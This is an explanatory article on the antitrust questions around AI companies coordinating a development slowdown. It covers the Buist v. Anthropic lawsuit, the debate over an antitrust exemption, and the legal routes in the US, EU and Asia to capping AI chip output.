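Four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* on 18 September in a federal court in northern California. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI of agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly. They want triple damages, a jury trial and an order to stop (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). According to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they hope to represent everyone in the United States who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and argue that a slowdown makes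 those subscriptions less valuable.

The plaintiffs rely on press reports and the executives' own public statements, without the secret emails or confessing member that cartel cases usually depend on. They treat Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. Amodei wrote that the companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. Two days later, Sam Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk and went ahead.

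The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety. The plaintiffs also don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. American law generally protects such requests, even when competitors make them together.

The companies had not commented when the Associated Press reported the suit on 19 September. Defendants usually start by asking the judge to dismiss the case, and a ruling can take months, so the court is unlikely to consider the safety argument before 2027.

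The plaintiffs would probably have the most trouble proving that the companies committed themselves to an agreement. Praising an essay is weak evidence of a commitment. Lehane's statement is stronger evidence, but the companies may have spent those weeks discussing outside evaluators or security, which would be much easier to defend.

The plaintiffs would also have to show that the slowdown cost them money by estimating how good the products would have been without it. The damages could still be large. If 20 million people paid $20 a month and a slowdown made each subscription worth 5 percent less, they would lose $240 million in a year, and the companies would owe triple that, or $720 million.

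A similar case against chip makers would be easier to win. If they agreed to make six million accelerators instead of ten million, their promise would be clear, and the price increase would be a reasonable measure of the damage. Under federal law, though, generally only direct customers can claim damages. Nvidia could sue TSMC, but it might not want to, because TSMC makes its chips.

### Should AI companies get an exemption?

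Amodei suggested in the essay that the US government mediate the companies' discussions, or at least waive antitrust law for "certain kinds of safety conversations". The industry seems to have asked for more. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, which would let them coordinate a slowdown.

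Earlier in 2026, senators sought a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But the plaintiffs in *Buist* pointed out in September that Congress had enacted no exemption.

The Trump administration's response has been mostly hostile. Three days after Amodei's essay, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because the regulations could shield them from challengers (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Another senior American official was more open, and said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

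People who want an exemption worry that fear of lawsuits will keep companies from even harmless cooperation. *Buist* makes that fear more reasonable, whether or not the plaintiffs win. An exemption could also let companies slow down together, since a company that slows down alone mostly helps its rivals.

Opponents think the companies would use an antitrust exemption to protect themselves. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for one "a ruse". Others think an exemption is unnecessary. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law gives AI companies more room to work together on safety than the debate suggests.

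Most of the antitrust experts surveyed in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, also opposed an exemption. Many of them preferred guidance from the authorities, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a plan the company has described. One expert warned that Congress would probably write a bad exemption. Another said an exemption could soon be obsolete, while the authorities can easily withdraw guidance that no longer makes sense. A third thought companies that explicitly coordinated would need an exemption or guidance, since tolerating coordination without either would be a slippery slope.

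Guidance is probably enough for sharing test results, but it wouldn't work for a cap on chips. A business review letter describes only what the Justice Department plans to do, so customers could still sue. The department would also have trouble approving a plain limit on output. As one of the Chamber's experts pointed out, the *Professional Engineers* decision arguably prevents the authorities from accepting less competition in exchange for more safety.

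### Europe, Taiwan and South Korea

An American exemption wouldn't protect chip makers anywhere else. The EU's main competition rule, Article 101 of its founding treaty, forbids agreements that limit production or technical development. The European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in 2021 for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The EU's competition chief has also said that competition between AI companies reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

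European law does allow agreements that limit competition if they bring progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary and leave enough competition. A Dutch case from 2013 shows how hard this test is to pass. Energy companies had agreed to close five old coal power stations as part of a national plan for cleaner energy. The competition authority estimated that the closures would cost electricity users about €75 million a year, while the cleaner air was worth about €30 million. It did not count lower carbon emissions as a benefit, because Europe's cap on emissions would let other companies emit the difference. The companies dropped the agreement, and the government later closed the power stations by tightening the legal standards.

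A safety cap might do better on such a calculation if officials accepted a large enough estimate of the danger from AI. But they would have to put a number on a disaster that has never happened, and most of the benefit would go to people who don't buy chips.

Taiwan's Fair Trade Act and South Korea's Monopoly Regulation and Fair Trade Act also forbid competitors to limit output together. Both let the authorities approve some exceptions, including agreements that help an industry through a slump. Chip makers couldn't plausibly ask for a slump exception while demand for chips exceeds supply.

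Following informal instructions is risky in South Korea too. In 2025 its competition authority fined the three big mobile phone companies roughly 100 billion won (about $70 million) for coordinating how they competed for each other's customers, although the companies said they had been following the telecoms regulator's guidance. Samsung and SK Hynix would want a written law before they limited memory production.

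### Three legal routes to a cap

Governments could let chip makers agree on a cap, order each of them to obey one, or set one by treaty and then order them to obey it.

| Route | Effect on chip makers | Who can escape it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exemption from competition law | They may agree to limit output | Any company that doesn't want to take part |
| Domestic law | They must limit output | Factories in other countries |
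| Treaty, with a law in each member country | They must limit output | Factories in countries that don't join |

An antitrust exemption is the weakest of these, because it allows a cartel without making anyone join or stay. Congress granted one in 1918 to American companies that cooperated on exports, and the copper cartel formed that year relied on it. But that law protects companies only if they don't restrict trade inside the United States, so it couldn't cover a worldwide cap.

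A domestic law avoids the cartel problem because the companies don't have to agree on anything. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court considered a Californian programme that let raisin growers sell only 30 percent of their crop freely and made them hand over the rest to a committee. The growers would have broken the Sherman Act if they had arranged this privately, but the Court allowed it because the state had imposed it.

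In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that the federal government had to pay growers for raisins it made them set aside, because it was taking their property. The Court distinguished this from a limit on production, even though both could cost a grower the same amount. A law that told Micron to make fewer memory chips would therefore be legally safer than one that made it hand over chips it had already produced.

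In Europe, the government would have to set the quotas itself. Italy had a law under which match manufacturers divided production among themselves, and in 2003 the EU's highest court ruled that the competition authority had to disregard that law. The EU avoided this problem with refrigerant gases by giving each company its quota directly.

Domestic law has limited reach, though. The United States could bind Nvidia and Micron but would have to rely on export controls to influence factories in Taiwan and South Korea. Each country would also be reluctant to act first, since its companies would lose sales to foreign ones.

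A treaty deals with that reluctance but is the slowest route. The US Senate has to approve treaties by a two-thirds majority, and each member country would then need its own law to bind its companies. The Montreal Protocol worked this way, so Du Pont never had to agree on quotas with its rivals.

Companies that obeyed their own government could still face lawsuits abroad. American buyers sued Chinese vitamin C makers in 2005 for fixing prices and limiting exports. The companies said their government had required it, and the Chinese government confirmed this, but the companies lost at trial in 2013 and owed about $147 million. An appeals court dismissed the case in 2021 out of respect for Chinese law. A treaty could protect TSMC and Samsung from such suits if every member promised to block them in its own courts.

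Chip makers might also have to talk to each other to make a treaty work, for example to match memory deliveries to the permitted number of accelerators. One model is a 1975 US law that protects oil companies from antitrust suits when they help the International Energy Agency share out oil in an emergency. Government officials have to monitor the meetings, and the companies have to keep full records. The protection covers only what the companies do to carry out the emergency plan, so they can't use the same meetings to fix prices.
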